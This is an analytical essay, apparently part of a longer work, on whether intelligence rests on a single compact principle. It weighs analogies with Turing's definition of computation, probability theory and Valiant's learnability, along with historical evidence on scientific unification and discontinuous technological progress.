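Abram Demski, who studied rational agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that intelligence is more like fitness in biology than momentum in physics, and thought this was a reason to look for a theory. Biologists before Darwin saw striking similarities between animals but couldn't explain them. Demski argued that giving up on a theory of intelligence because it won't look like physics would be like telling those biologists they didn't need the theory of evolution.

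A critic answered that engineers can build only on ideas that make very precise predictions. Programmers can write "x + y" without thinking about how the machine adds, because it practically always adds correctly, and this reliability lets them stack thousands of such ideas on top of each other. A theory of intelligence might be more like historians' theories about why the industrial revolution began in England, which are interesting but don't help anyone start another one. Demski replied that biologists have built on the concept of fitness, for example in the theory of why animals help their relatives. He and the critic agreed that there is probably more to learn about ideal reasoners, and differed mainly over how much it would help people build real ones.

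## Is intelligence like computation in the ways that matter?

Much of the hope for a compact principle of intelligence comes from the example of computation. Aaronson used it against Pinker, and Ruthenis based his threshold on it. Intelligence and computation both involve mental work and both seemed vague for a long time, and machines can do at least some of each. But philosophers who study analogies would ask which of these similarities, if any, had to do with the discovery of 1936.

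### Which similarities count

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Paul Bartha uses Reid's argument as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). In an argument of this kind, two things share some features, so a further feature of the more familiar one may belong to the other too.

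Counting shared features is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed writing an analogy as a table, with a column for each of the two things compared. Similarities run across the table, and connections between features run down each column. "Has a moon" appears in both of Reid's columns, but it supports his conclusion only if moons have something to do with life. Hesse required observable similarities, a causal connection between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known difference in anything essential to that connection. Bartha thinks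 this is on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His argument was good, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed rods. Analogies in mathematics can't meet the causal requirement either, because mathematics has no causes.

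Bartha's own test has two parts. In the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one. And there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the other case. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? To find out whether the analogy is good, we look at a proof for rectangles. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so for sides a and b

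(a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab)

and the two are equal only if a = b. The perimeter fixes the left-hand side, so the area ab is largest when the sides are equal. The faces of a box have areas ab, bc and ca, and the same fact about averages holds for three numbers:

(ab + bc + ca)/3 ≥ ∛(ab × bc × ca) = (abc)^(2/3)

The surface area fixes the left-hand side, so the volume abc is largest when the three face areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The analogy works because the fact that makes the theorem true for rectangles also holds in three dimensions.

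Analogies often show only that an idea is worth investigating, not that it is probable. Intelligence is a subject we don't yet understand well. People tend to use analogies on such subjects because analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, as the philosopher Easwaran notes in *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book on analogy.

### Why calculation had a compact definition

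Computation was a vague notion that turned out to have a short, exact definition, and people hope the same is true of intelligence. We know fairly well why computation had one. The notion of calculating by rule already excluded insight, so Turing could break a human clerk's work into trivial steps and list them in a finite table.

People who want a theory of intelligence are asking what makes some computations intelligent, which the logicians left out. If a computer can imitate a brain, some table of instructions would produce everything Einstein wrote, one trivial step at a time. Turing's definition covers both that table and the stroke-adding machine's, but gives no way to tell which is intelligent.

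Turing thought intelligence required more than carrying out a program. *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (2016) quotes his remark that an infant's mind needs both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. By discipline he meant carrying out a program, which a universal machine can do perfectly.

By Bartha's test, this is a critical difference. Intelligence could still have a compact definition, but not for the same reason computation does. It is still worth checking whether intelligence has the other features that made the definition of computation convincing.

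### Agreed cases and rival definitions

Before 1936, mathematicians agreed on which familiar procedures were calculations, including long division and Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Any definition that excluded these would have been wrong. People also agree about some cases of intelligence, but not about the central one, since LeCun denies that humans are generally intelligent. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?* (2024) that even psychologists can't agree on one definition of intelligence.

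A definition of calculability only has to determine whether a given function is calculable. Intelligence comes in degrees and covers many tasks, so a definition of it must also determine how much each task counts.

The strongest sign of success in defining computation in the 1930s was that definitions with quite different starting points described the same functions. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the current definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

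The choice of definition makes a large difference, as two imaginary AIs show. The veteran does every paid job better than people but can never learn anything new. The student knows almost nothing but can learn any human skill within a week and then outdo people at it. Here is how they fare under four of the paper's definitions. The second comes from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and the third from the AI researcher François Chollet.

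| Definition | Veteran | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | yes | no |
| Matches a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency (Hendrycks) | mostly | no |
| Acquires new skills efficiently (Chollet) | no | yes |
| Can learn to outdo people at anything they can do (Goldfeder and colleagues) | no | yes |

Two definitions of computability that disagreed this much would not have persuaded anyone that they described the same thing.

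New definitions continue to appear. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, a blog post for an MIT laboratory, generalises Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. Agent B talks to a partner that is either another copy of B or an agent A pretending to be B, with equal chances, and then guesses which it was. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if

P(B guesses correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε

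where ε is a small margin. The idea is that if B can't tell A from itself, then A can do whatever B can do, at least as far as B can judge.

If A is at least as intelligent as B, and B as C, then A should be at least as intelligent as C. Mitropolsky found this hard to prove. His proof covers only a special class of agents in a modified version of the test, and it omits some details. Imitation can also depend on things other than intelligence. Suppose B is dull but knows a secret password, and always asks its partner for it. An agent without the password can't pass for B, however clever it is, so by this definition it isn't at least as intelligent as B.

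Definitions of learning have not converged either. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) points out that learning, unlike computation, has no universal characterisation. It considers a definition in which a program repeatedly improves its model of something, and each new version must be at least as good as the last. But this definition excludes some real learning processes because they occasionally make the model worse.

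Equivalence proofs were an important reason to trust the definition of computability, and there is nothing like them yet for intelligence. The definitions of intelligence could still converge, since logicians had no equivalence proofs in 1930 either.

### Speed and memory

The universal machine has a rough counterpart in problem solving. Salamon and colleagues describe an algorithm, published by Hutter in 2002, that finds and runs a nearly optimal method for any problem in a given class. Its running time is at most about five times the best time that can be proven for any method, plus a constant. The algorithm searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within some time limit, while running the best program it has found so far.

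The algorithm is impractical because its constant overhead includes the search for a useful proof. If the shortest such proof is 300 bits long, trying every string of that length takes 2^300 attempts, or about 2 × 10^90. The algorithm is therefore nearly as fast as any specialized algorithm only on problems larger than anyone will ever have.

Turing could ignore such constants, because a function is computable however long the calculation takes. Codebreaking shows why a theory of intelligence can't ignore them. A common kind of secret key has 128 bits, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A short program can break the code by trying each key in turn, but at a trillion keys a second, it could take 10 billion billion years. A person who found a way to do it in an afternoon would be a genius, even though the new method would differ only in speed and a logician would consider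 the problem already solved.

The same is true of planning. A situation made up of 50 things that can each be on or off has 2^50 possible states, about a million billion. A planner that has to consider all of them is useless, while one that considers only the three things that matter can finish at once. Goldfeder and colleagues cite proofs that even standard planning problems become intractable in the worst case, and infer that there is no reason for planning to take little computation in every possible environment.

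Salamon and colleagues cite a theorem by Manuel Blum that limits how far any general procedure can speed up other computations. They suggest that there may be no faster way to predict some physical processes than to let them happen. If so, no finite intelligence could gain insight into everything.

A theory that includes running time can still be elegant. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The same problems are tractable on nearly every ordinary kind of computer, so tractability is almost as independent of the machine as computability is. (Quantum computers are probably an exception.) But the standard is coarse. If n is 1 million, a machine that does a billion steps a second takes about a thousandth of a second to do n steps and about 30 years to do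 n³. Both methods count as tractable, but only the first is fast enough for an animal to recognise a predator in time to escape.

### The argument from Turing machines

LeCun's claim that human generality is an illusion led to a public argument in December 2025. In the podcast, quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he said that people are general only in the problems they can imagine, and that there are many they can't. The Decoder reports that Hassabis replied on X, accepting that every finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he said that in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense", the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that brains and the large AI models are approximate Turing machines.

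Ruthenis's argument for a threshold also depends on this property. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the instruction table of any Turing machine, so people with pencils are universal.

This is correct, but following a table of instructions requires no understanding of what they do. Someone who has never heard of chess could work through a chess program by hand and play well, though very slowly. A phone carries out more than a billion steps a second, so a person doing one step a second would need about 32 years to match one second of its work. The program would contain all the knowledge of chess, and the person's universality would not have helped to write it.

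Universality is not enough for general intelligence, because systems with no intelligence at all can be universal too. One example is an endless row of black and white squares that all update at the same time. A square becomes white if it and both its neighbours are black, if all three are white, or if only its left neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes black. Matthew Cook proved that this row, with a suitable starting pattern, can imitate any Turing machine.

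A brain by itself is not universal, because universality requires unlimited memory and a device with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states. Turing's clerk is universal only together with the paper. Hassabis's word "approximate" allows for this limit, but it makes universality a matter of degree, since finite machines differ in how many programs they can hold and how long those programs take to run. Only machines with unlimited memory, which cannot exist, have the sharp threshold between universal and not universal that Ruthenis wanted to borrow from computation. One of his readers accepted that universality is all-or-nothing, but expected the abilities behind it to grow gradually and thought that language models might already be universal.

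Being able to compute something is also different from being able to learn it. If learning means working out a pattern from examples, Hassabis's claim is false for any fixed program. Legg proved that for every such program, some computable sequence hardly more complex than the program itself is one it never learns to predict, however much time, memory and data it gets. Hassabis may have meant only that, for anything computable, some setting of the brain's connections would compute it. But then his claim doesn't cover how the brain would arrive at that setting.

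His claim is much more plausible for instruction. A person who is given the program that generates the sequence can predict it with pencil and paper. So universality explains fairly well why people can follow any exact procedure that someone else has found.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately universal, and that even if they were, it would not matter, given people's limits. LeCun's own argument is not much better. People can imagine chess but, as he says, are terrible at it, so the problems people can imagine are not the same as those they are good at. Problems that nobody can imagine are also hard to count. Ruthenis has the opposite difficulty. He points out that people have never met anything they couldn't model, but they might not notice if they had.

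Hassabis had a better reply that doesn't rely on Turing machines. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess in the first place, as well as science and the 747. This is good evidence that human abilities are very broad, but it doesn't show whether they come from one principle or many.

### The argument from probability

Ruthenis's other mathematical model is probability theory, where a few requirements on reasoning determine the rules. It is a better precedent in one respect, because people did reach the same rules from independent starting points. Richard Cox derived them from requirements of consistency, while Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued from bets. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 60% to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for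 one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost £1.20 and always pay £1, so the person loses 20p whatever the weather. Following the rules of probability prevents sure losses of this kind.

But the rules leave the starting beliefs open, so two people can follow them exactly and reach very different conclusions. Suppose both watch a coin land heads ten times in a row, and each thinks the coin is either fair or two-headed. A two-headed coin is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as a fair one to give this result. The first person began with even odds, so the odds are now 1,024 to 1 and she is 99.9% sure that the coin has two heads. The second began with odds of a million to one against, so he now thinks the probability is about 0.1%.

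They will come to agree if the coin keeps landing heads. After 20 heads, the second person thinks the two possibilities are about equally likely. But more evidence can't bring people to agree if they give the same probabilities to everything they will observe and disagree only about things they won't observe. For example, AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tests the threat, although its reasoning is consistent.

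The rules also don't help much with doing the calculations. A full set of beliefs about n yes-or-no facts requires 2^n − 1 numbers. For 30 symptoms of a disease this is about a billion, and for 300 facts it is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. People and programs avoid this by assuming that most facts don't affect each other directly. If each of the 300 facts depends directly on at most three others, 2,400 numbers are enough.

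Even then, answering questions can take far too long or be impossible. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) cites a result that no method can answer questions quickly about every such network of facts unless many other famously hard problems are also easy. It also cites a result that, for some pairs of quantities that can each take any value between 0 and 1, no program can work out the probabilities of one given the other, even though a program can generate the pair. A program that could work out those probabilities would also solve the halting problem.

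Of the four senses of "principle", probability theory fits the ideal standard, but provides only part of it. It determines how to revise beliefs, but a mind also needs initial beliefs and a way to reach conclusions in the time available. There may be a compact theory of those two parts as well, but the success of probability theory is little reason to expect one.

### The argument from simple hardware

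Salamon and colleagues made a more careful argument from computation, using what happened when engineers built real computers. They asked about the "intelligibility of intelligence", meaning how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, rather than being a collection of special cases. If intelligibility is high, human-level AI should come from a conceptual breakthrough and arrive with little warning, and if it is low, progress should be gradual.

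Fairly simple hardware designs work well for a great many tasks that their designers never considered. Turing's theory did not guarantee this, because it ignores time and memory, and every task might have needed its own hardware. Salamon and colleagues count this generality as evidence that intelligence is intelligible, for two reasons. First, designing efficient hardware is part of designing an AI, and that part has a simple solution. Second, hardware designers did not have to tailor the machine to each mental task.

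This is better evidence than the argument from Turing machines because it takes time and memory into account, but it is weak by Bartha's test. Hardware can be simple because it leaves the difficult work to software. A processor only has to add, compare and copy numbers, and programmers write a different program for every task, so we shouldn't expect the software to be simple too.

Salamon and colleagues accept that simple hardware doesn't settle whether a perfectly general learner can run on a real machine. They also infer from the no-free-lunch theorem that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share something it can use.

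Their other evidence, from animals, culture and AI research, is mixed. The scientific method and markets are simple ideas that made whole societies more effective, but potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals did too, and those are separate inventions with little in common. Their contrasting examples from AI are Bayesian networks, a general way of reasoning with probabilities, and PageRank, the special-purpose algorithm behind Google's search results.

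"How Intelligible Is Intelligence?" (2010) begins by saying that the evidence modestly favours a relatively high estimate of intelligibility. By the end, it says only that the evidence "weakly suggests" that methods for designing AI may be relatively intelligible, and calls this "extremely preliminary". Its caution about the analogy with computation still seems right, since later progress in AI doesn't strengthen the inference from simple hardware to simple intelligence.

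### Valiant's educability

Valiant has tried to do for a human capacity what Turing did for calculation. He regards "intelligence" as too vague to define and has looked for a more precise concept to replace it.

His first definition, from the 1980s, was of learning from examples. He called it probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner sees examples, drawn at random and correctly labelled, and has to produce a rule for labelling new ones. It can learn a class of rules if, whichever rule in the class is the true one and however the examples are distributed,

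P(its rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples) ≥ 1 − δ

The definition requires the learner to achieve this for any ε and δ above zero, with the examples and time it needs growing no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Valiant said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast that the main limits on learning are computational, although some are statistical.

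Suppose, for example, that mushrooms have 20 yes-or-no features, and that the edible ones are exactly those that meet some list of conditions, such as "white and without a ring". The list can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3^20 possible lists, about 3.5 billion. A simple learner starts with all 40 conditions and crosses out any that an edible mushroom fails to meet. Any list that is wrong more than 5% of the time has a chance of less than 0.95^520 of agreeing with 520 random examples. The chance that even one such list agrees with all of them is therefore less than

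3^20 × 0.95^520 ≈ 0.009

So after 520 mushrooms, the learner is more than 99% certain to have a rule that is at least 95% accurate. (It would still be unwise to bet one's life on the next mushroom. As Valiant says, the guarantee is about averages and is very weak for any single case.)

This doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the learner assumes that the true rule is a list of conditions. The definition specifies exactly what counts as successful learning, but someone still has to choose the class of rules.

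Learnability also has some of the robustness of computability. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that if one method can always do slightly better than guessing on a class of rules, another can learn the class to any desired accuracy. But changing how the learner gets its information can change what it can learn efficiently. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 how to learn the behaviour of any finite automaton, roughly a Turing machine without a tape, if the learner can test how the automaton treats inputs of its choice. Valiant and Michael Kearns later showed that a method for learning this behaviour efficiently from random examples alone could be used to break widely trusted codes. Computability is more robust than this, because its standard definitions all agree on what a machine can compute.

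Valiant's 2024 book, *The Importance of Being Educable*, extends this approach from learning to education. An educable system can learn from examples, take in knowledge that someone describes to it, and combine what it has learned in both ways. For example, a child learns from examples which animals are dogs, and later a parent tells the child that a growling dog may bite. When the child meets an unfamiliar growling dog, the child can combine the two pieces of knowledge and keep away. Dogs can learn by trial and error but not from written explanations, and Valiant thinks this combination of abilities makes humans unique.

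The idea fits the correct part of Hassabis's argument, since people can follow any procedure that someone explains exactly. It also allows for differences in ability. All general-purpose computers can compute the same functions, but they differ in memory and speed. In Valiant's account, educable systems can likewise share one basic capacity but differ in how well they carry it out.

Carroll calls Valiant's claim about humans an untested conjecture. A successful test would show that educability separates people from other animals, but not that it is the only natural way to define the ability people have. To show that, someone would need to start from a different idea and arrive at the same set of systems, as Church and Turing started from different ideas and arrived at the same set of functions.

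Sutskever's eager teenager, Chollet's efficient learner and the adaptable AI that Goldfeder and colleagues propose all put learning ahead of knowing. But Kleene could prove that two definitions of computability agreed because both were exact. Goldfeder and colleagues' definition is less exact, because it leaves open which tasks count as useful. The definitions of intelligence can also disagree about simple cases. For example, an AI that mastered any video game within an hour but couldn't understand the instructions would do well on a test of how fast it learns new games, but it would not be educable.

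## Do past breakthroughs make another one likely?

Even if computation is a poor model for intelligence, the optimists could still be right, because short ideas have cleared up a great deal of confusion in many other subjects. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues from the examples of the motions of the planets, the chemical elements and the diversity of life.

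In the sixteenth century, he writes, only a foolish optimist could have imagined that one simple set of principles covered the sun, the moon, the planets, the comets and the stars. In the seventeenth, Isaac Newton's law of gravitation did so, and it also explained the tides and the paths of projectiles on earth. One calculation shows how much a single rule can do. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and the moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as an apple on a tree is. The earth should therefore pull the moon off a straight line 60² = 3,600 times more weakly than it pulls the apple:

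9.8 / 3,600 ≈ 0.0027 metres per second per second

The moon's distance and the length of the month give the same figure.

Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight and saw that their properties recur. He left gaps for undiscovered elements, and predicted one with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Chemists isolated that element, germanium, in 1886, and the modern values are 72.6 and 5.3. A few rules of quantum mechanics later explained the table. Natural selection, Nielsen's third example, explains why there are so many kinds of living thing, but unlike the other two, it doesn't let anyone derive a particular case, such as the giraffe.

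### What a list of successes can show

Nielsen draws a modest conclusion. He thinks it unwise to rule out a simple explanation of intelligence merely because what brains do looks very complicated. One could also use his examples to argue for something much stronger, that since complex-looking subjects have so often turned out to rest on a simple idea, we should expect the same of intelligence. The two arguments need different evidence, and Bayes's rule shows why:

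odds of a principle, now that the subject looks complex = odds beforehand × P(looks complex, given a principle) / P(looks complex, given none)

The examples show that a subject with a simple principle can look hopeless until someone finds the principle. Suppose that 80% of such subjects look complex beforehand, and that every subject without a simple principle does too. If the odds that intelligence has a simple principle start out even, its apparent complexity lowers them to 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. That is a small drop from 50%, so Nielsen's modest conclusion is sound.

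But if only one subject in 50 has a principle, the same fraction leaves a probability of 1.6%. The stronger argument depends on the odds beforehand, which we can't get from a list of successes without knowing how many similar subjects there were. Three successes would be a rate of 75% among four such subjects, but only 1% among 300.

Nobody knows how often complex-looking subjects yield a general principle, partly because textbooks teach the ideas that worked. It is also unclear how to count subjects that are still unsettled. Suppose historians agreed on 50 complex-looking subjects, of which 10 had yielded a principle, 10 had turned out to need many separate explanations, and 30 remained unsettled. The final success rate could then be anything from 20% to 80%. It is also hard to decide whether chemistry, for example, should count as one subject or whether burning, acids, metals and dyes should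 each count separately.

### Principles that turned out not to exist

Scientists have also proposed unifying principles that were false. In the early eighteenth century the German chemist Georg Stahl popularised phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. The theory explained that charcoal leaves little ash because it is nearly all phlogiston, and that a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can hold no more. Stahl also treated rusting as a slow kind of burning, which is correct. But metals gain weight when they turn to ash or rust, and in the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier showed that they take something in from the air, which he named oxygen.

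Many chemists and physicians once held that living things contain a vital force that ordinary matter lacks. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance known from urine, without a kidney, and over the next century biologists found out how cells digest, move, repair themselves and divide. Their explanations involved enzymes, membranes, genes and thousands of chemical reactions, rather than one thing that did everything the vital force was supposed to do.

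| Subject | Proposed principle | What scientists believe now |
|---|---|---|
| Motions in the sky | gravitation | the same principle, in Einstein's improved form |
| Burning | phlogiston | one principle, combination with oxygen |
| Heat | caloric, a weightless fluid | one principle, the motion of particles |
| Life | vital force | many mechanisms, with a shared genetic code |
| Disease | imbalance of four bodily fluids | many causes, such as germs, genes, poisons and poor diet |

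Three of these five subjects have a unifying principle today, but that 60% depends on which subjects the table includes, so we can't use it to estimate the chance of another breakthrough.

Nielsen remarks that people who deny that computers could be intelligent will one day seem much like the vitalists. The vitalists wrongly believed that life was beyond ordinary chemistry and that a single thing, the vital force, separated the living from the dead. Someone who expects one principle of intelligence rejects the first belief, but may be repeating the second mistake by assuming that a single thing separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones.

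Nielsen says he has a "prejudice" in favour of a simple algorithm, mainly because the idea is optimistic and optimists try more things. That can be a good reason to look for a principle even if it probably doesn't exist, since a 5% chance of a great discovery may be worth a career, but it isn't evidence that the principle exists. He doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program of a thousand lines or fewer. He ends with the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said during a debate about AI in the 1980s that some of these developments might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen thinks the key is simple, powerful ideas, but expects that we will need many of them. If he is right, the history of research on intelligence will resemble the whole history of physics more than Newton's discovery.

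### Theories that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has used the history of science for a broader argument, which he published in a 2006 book. Scientists, he says, regularly fail to think of good theories. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, describe the pattern: a scientist who chooses the most promising theory available is at the same moment failing to conceive of others that scientists will later accept. The argument goes roughly as follows:

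1. Past scientists accepted the theory that best fitted their evidence, out of those they had thought of.
2. Again and again, a later theory would have fitted that evidence about as well, but nobody had thought of it yet.
3. Scientists today are not very different in this respect.
4. So today's best theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin, who explained heredity by supposing that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs. It seems never to have occurred to him that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, though this idea fitted what he knew at least as well. Samuel Ruhmkorff explains that even if scientists later think of the rival and test it, by then there will probably be new rivals that they haven't thought of. Stanford concludes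 that we should withhold belief from even our best theories.

If he is right, the correct theory of intelligence may well be one that nobody has imagined. But an unimagined theory need not be a unifying one. In medicine, the better theory replaced one cause of disease with hundreds. Suppose we are 90% sure that an unknown theory of intelligence would beat all the present ones, and that one such replacement in five makes its subject simpler. The chance of a new unifying theory is then

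0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

and Stanford's argument supplies only the first number. It would also apply to a general principle of intelligence after its discovery, so anyone who relies on it to expect the principle should be ready to doubt the principle later.

*Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes Stanford's argument as an induction from all fields and periods of science. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Finnur Dellsén objects that the chance of an unconceived rival varies with how scientific communities work and how much time has passed since a theory first appeared. If many people have searched for a long time and found nothing, that is some evidence that there is nothing to find.

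The same reasoning applies to the search for a principle of intelligence, which has gone on for about seven decades. Suppose the principle had a 50% chance of existing at the start, and that researchers had a 20% chance per decade of finding it if it existed. The chance of missing it for seven decades is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, so the probability that it exists has fallen to 17%. With a 3% chance per decade, it has fallen only to 45%. The long failure is therefore weaker evidence against a principle for people who think the field has mostly looked in the wrong place, as Deutsch and Sutskever do in their different ways, than for those who think the search was thorough.

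### Sudden jumps in technology

A new principle might show up as a sudden jump in what machines can do, and researchers have counted such jumps in other technologies. The largest collection is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts expanded until 2020. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 a year. If it reached 800 five years later, 100 years' worth of progress happened in 5, so the jump came 95 years early. The investigation calls a jump of at least 100 years "large", and also "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

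Researchers studied 38 trends, such as the heights of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, 15 had a large jump, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Of the 63 events that caused the jumps, only ten produced one that was both large and robust.

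Such jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, but the AI Impacts researchers treat this as an upper limit because they had picked trends in which they expected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count posted on LessWrong, put the figure at perhaps 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, and its author thought even that might be too high. In the AI Impacts data, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which implies about a 3% chance of one in the next 30 years. Those jumps made up about 14% of total progress. The 14% figure is more relevant than the 3% for someone who thinks AI still has a long way to go and will cover the distance quickly.

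The size of a jump can also depend on how one extends the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential, the ship came around 400 years early. But the record weight for warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that fits this growth, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

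The causes of the ten jumps matter more to the question of a principle, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes the jumps one by one. The atomic bomb is the best example of a jump that came from a new idea. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons, which relied on newly discovered physics, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT by the same measure. A new theory of bridge design also contributed to the George Washington Bridge.

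Most of the others needed no new principle. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about 1 mile, apparently because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and didn't mind that the gun was inaccurate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly 1,600 miles without stopping until 1919. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic then jumped to four times that of the fastest liners.

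The jump in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, even went against the accepted theory. Physicists understood the 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 experimenters found a material that superconducts at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, and physicists still don't agree on why.

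Important ideas can also arrive without a jump. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years for AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, although it had only two years of earlier results for comparison. Penicillin also produced no such jump in reducing deaths from syphilis. The discovery of computation would not have appeared in such data, because nobody could calculate any faster in 1937 than in 1935. Grace lists whether jumps come from insights as a question she has yet to answer.

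### Few steps or many

A central issue in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson was whether AI will need a few large insights or many small ones. In 2002 Yudkowsky had described intelligence as the product of a complex set of principles, but in the debate he argued that a small team with the right insights might pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson disagreed, and *Secret sauce for intelligence* summarises his main evidence, a large literature on economic and ecological innovation according to which the vast majority of innovation consists of small gains.

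Even if most innovations are small, a few large ones can still produce much of the growth. Suppose 99 innovations each improve a machine by 1% and one doubles its performance. The small innovations together multiply performance by about 2.7, but the large one still accounts for about 41% of the growth, measured in logarithms so that equal percentage gains count equally. Hanson's argument requires small innovations to produce most of the growth as well as to outnumber the large ones. The AI Impacts data give him some support, since large and robust jumps account for only 16% of logarithmic progress even in trends chosen for their jumps.

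Hanson later said that the main disagreement was about "the lumpiness and number of key insights" that a general AI would need. He wrote that people who think AI is an exception should compile a formal dataset of software projects and show that some kinds of AI software advance in unusually large steps, which would be a fair test. On a related claim, he granted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

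Large steps and a simple principle don't have to go together. A stone arch has many parts and can't stand until the last one is in place, and a complicated mind might likewise start to work suddenly. A simple idea might also take effect gradually if it needs more computing power than anyone can afford at first. The wiki page makes this second point, and adds that the lack of jumps in the past is therefore little evidence about whether a simple core exists. Even if Hanson is right about large steps, there could still be a general principle.

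Financial incentives also affect how likely large jumps are. AI Impacts separated measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. It found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends of the first kind and in none of 6 of the second. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference makes sense, because people who are already trying hard to improve something tend to have made the easy improvements.

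In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes this point about AI. He says it is rather rare for a technology with extreme profit potential to have a sudden breakthrough that unlocks massive new capabilities and could have happened many years earlier. He offers some exceptions:

- The torpedo bat, which caught on in baseball in 2025, is thickest where the batter usually hits the ball.
- Luggage makers put wheels on suitcases surprisingly late.
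- Bitcoin combined techniques that cryptographers mostly had by the end of the 1990s, and appeared about ten years later.
- Nuclear chain reactions released far more energy than any chemical process, though Byrnes calls this case arguable.

The first two examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but neither produced a massive new capability, and neither had nearly as much money behind it as AI has. Bitcoin is a better example, since it had obvious profit potential and needed no new science.

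Nuclear chain reactions could hardly have come much sooner than they did. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942. Byrnes anticipates this objection and replies that a gap in some other field could be holding up the next kind of AI, just as a gap in nuclear physics held up chain reactions. That is possible, but then the example is evidence that a breakthrough may have to wait for a discovery elsewhere, not that people miss valuable ideas within their reach. We can't tell from the history of technology whether the next kind of AI depends on such a discovery.

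Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A $1 million prize hasn't produced a proof, but the eventual proof might still be elegant. His other example from mathematics is Judea Pearl's framework for cause and effect, which he considers simple, but which came only after decades of confusion among people who cared about the answer. Pearl's framework is the closest precedent for Byrnes's argument because it required a new way of thinking rather than an experiment. But Byrnes says his strongest argument is the human cortex, which already runs a learning algorithm that nobody has worked out.

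### How long until the next advance?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander responds to people who think AGI is far away because language models can't become AGI. He argues that even if AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, that advance could come soon. Based on past advances, he gives it a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

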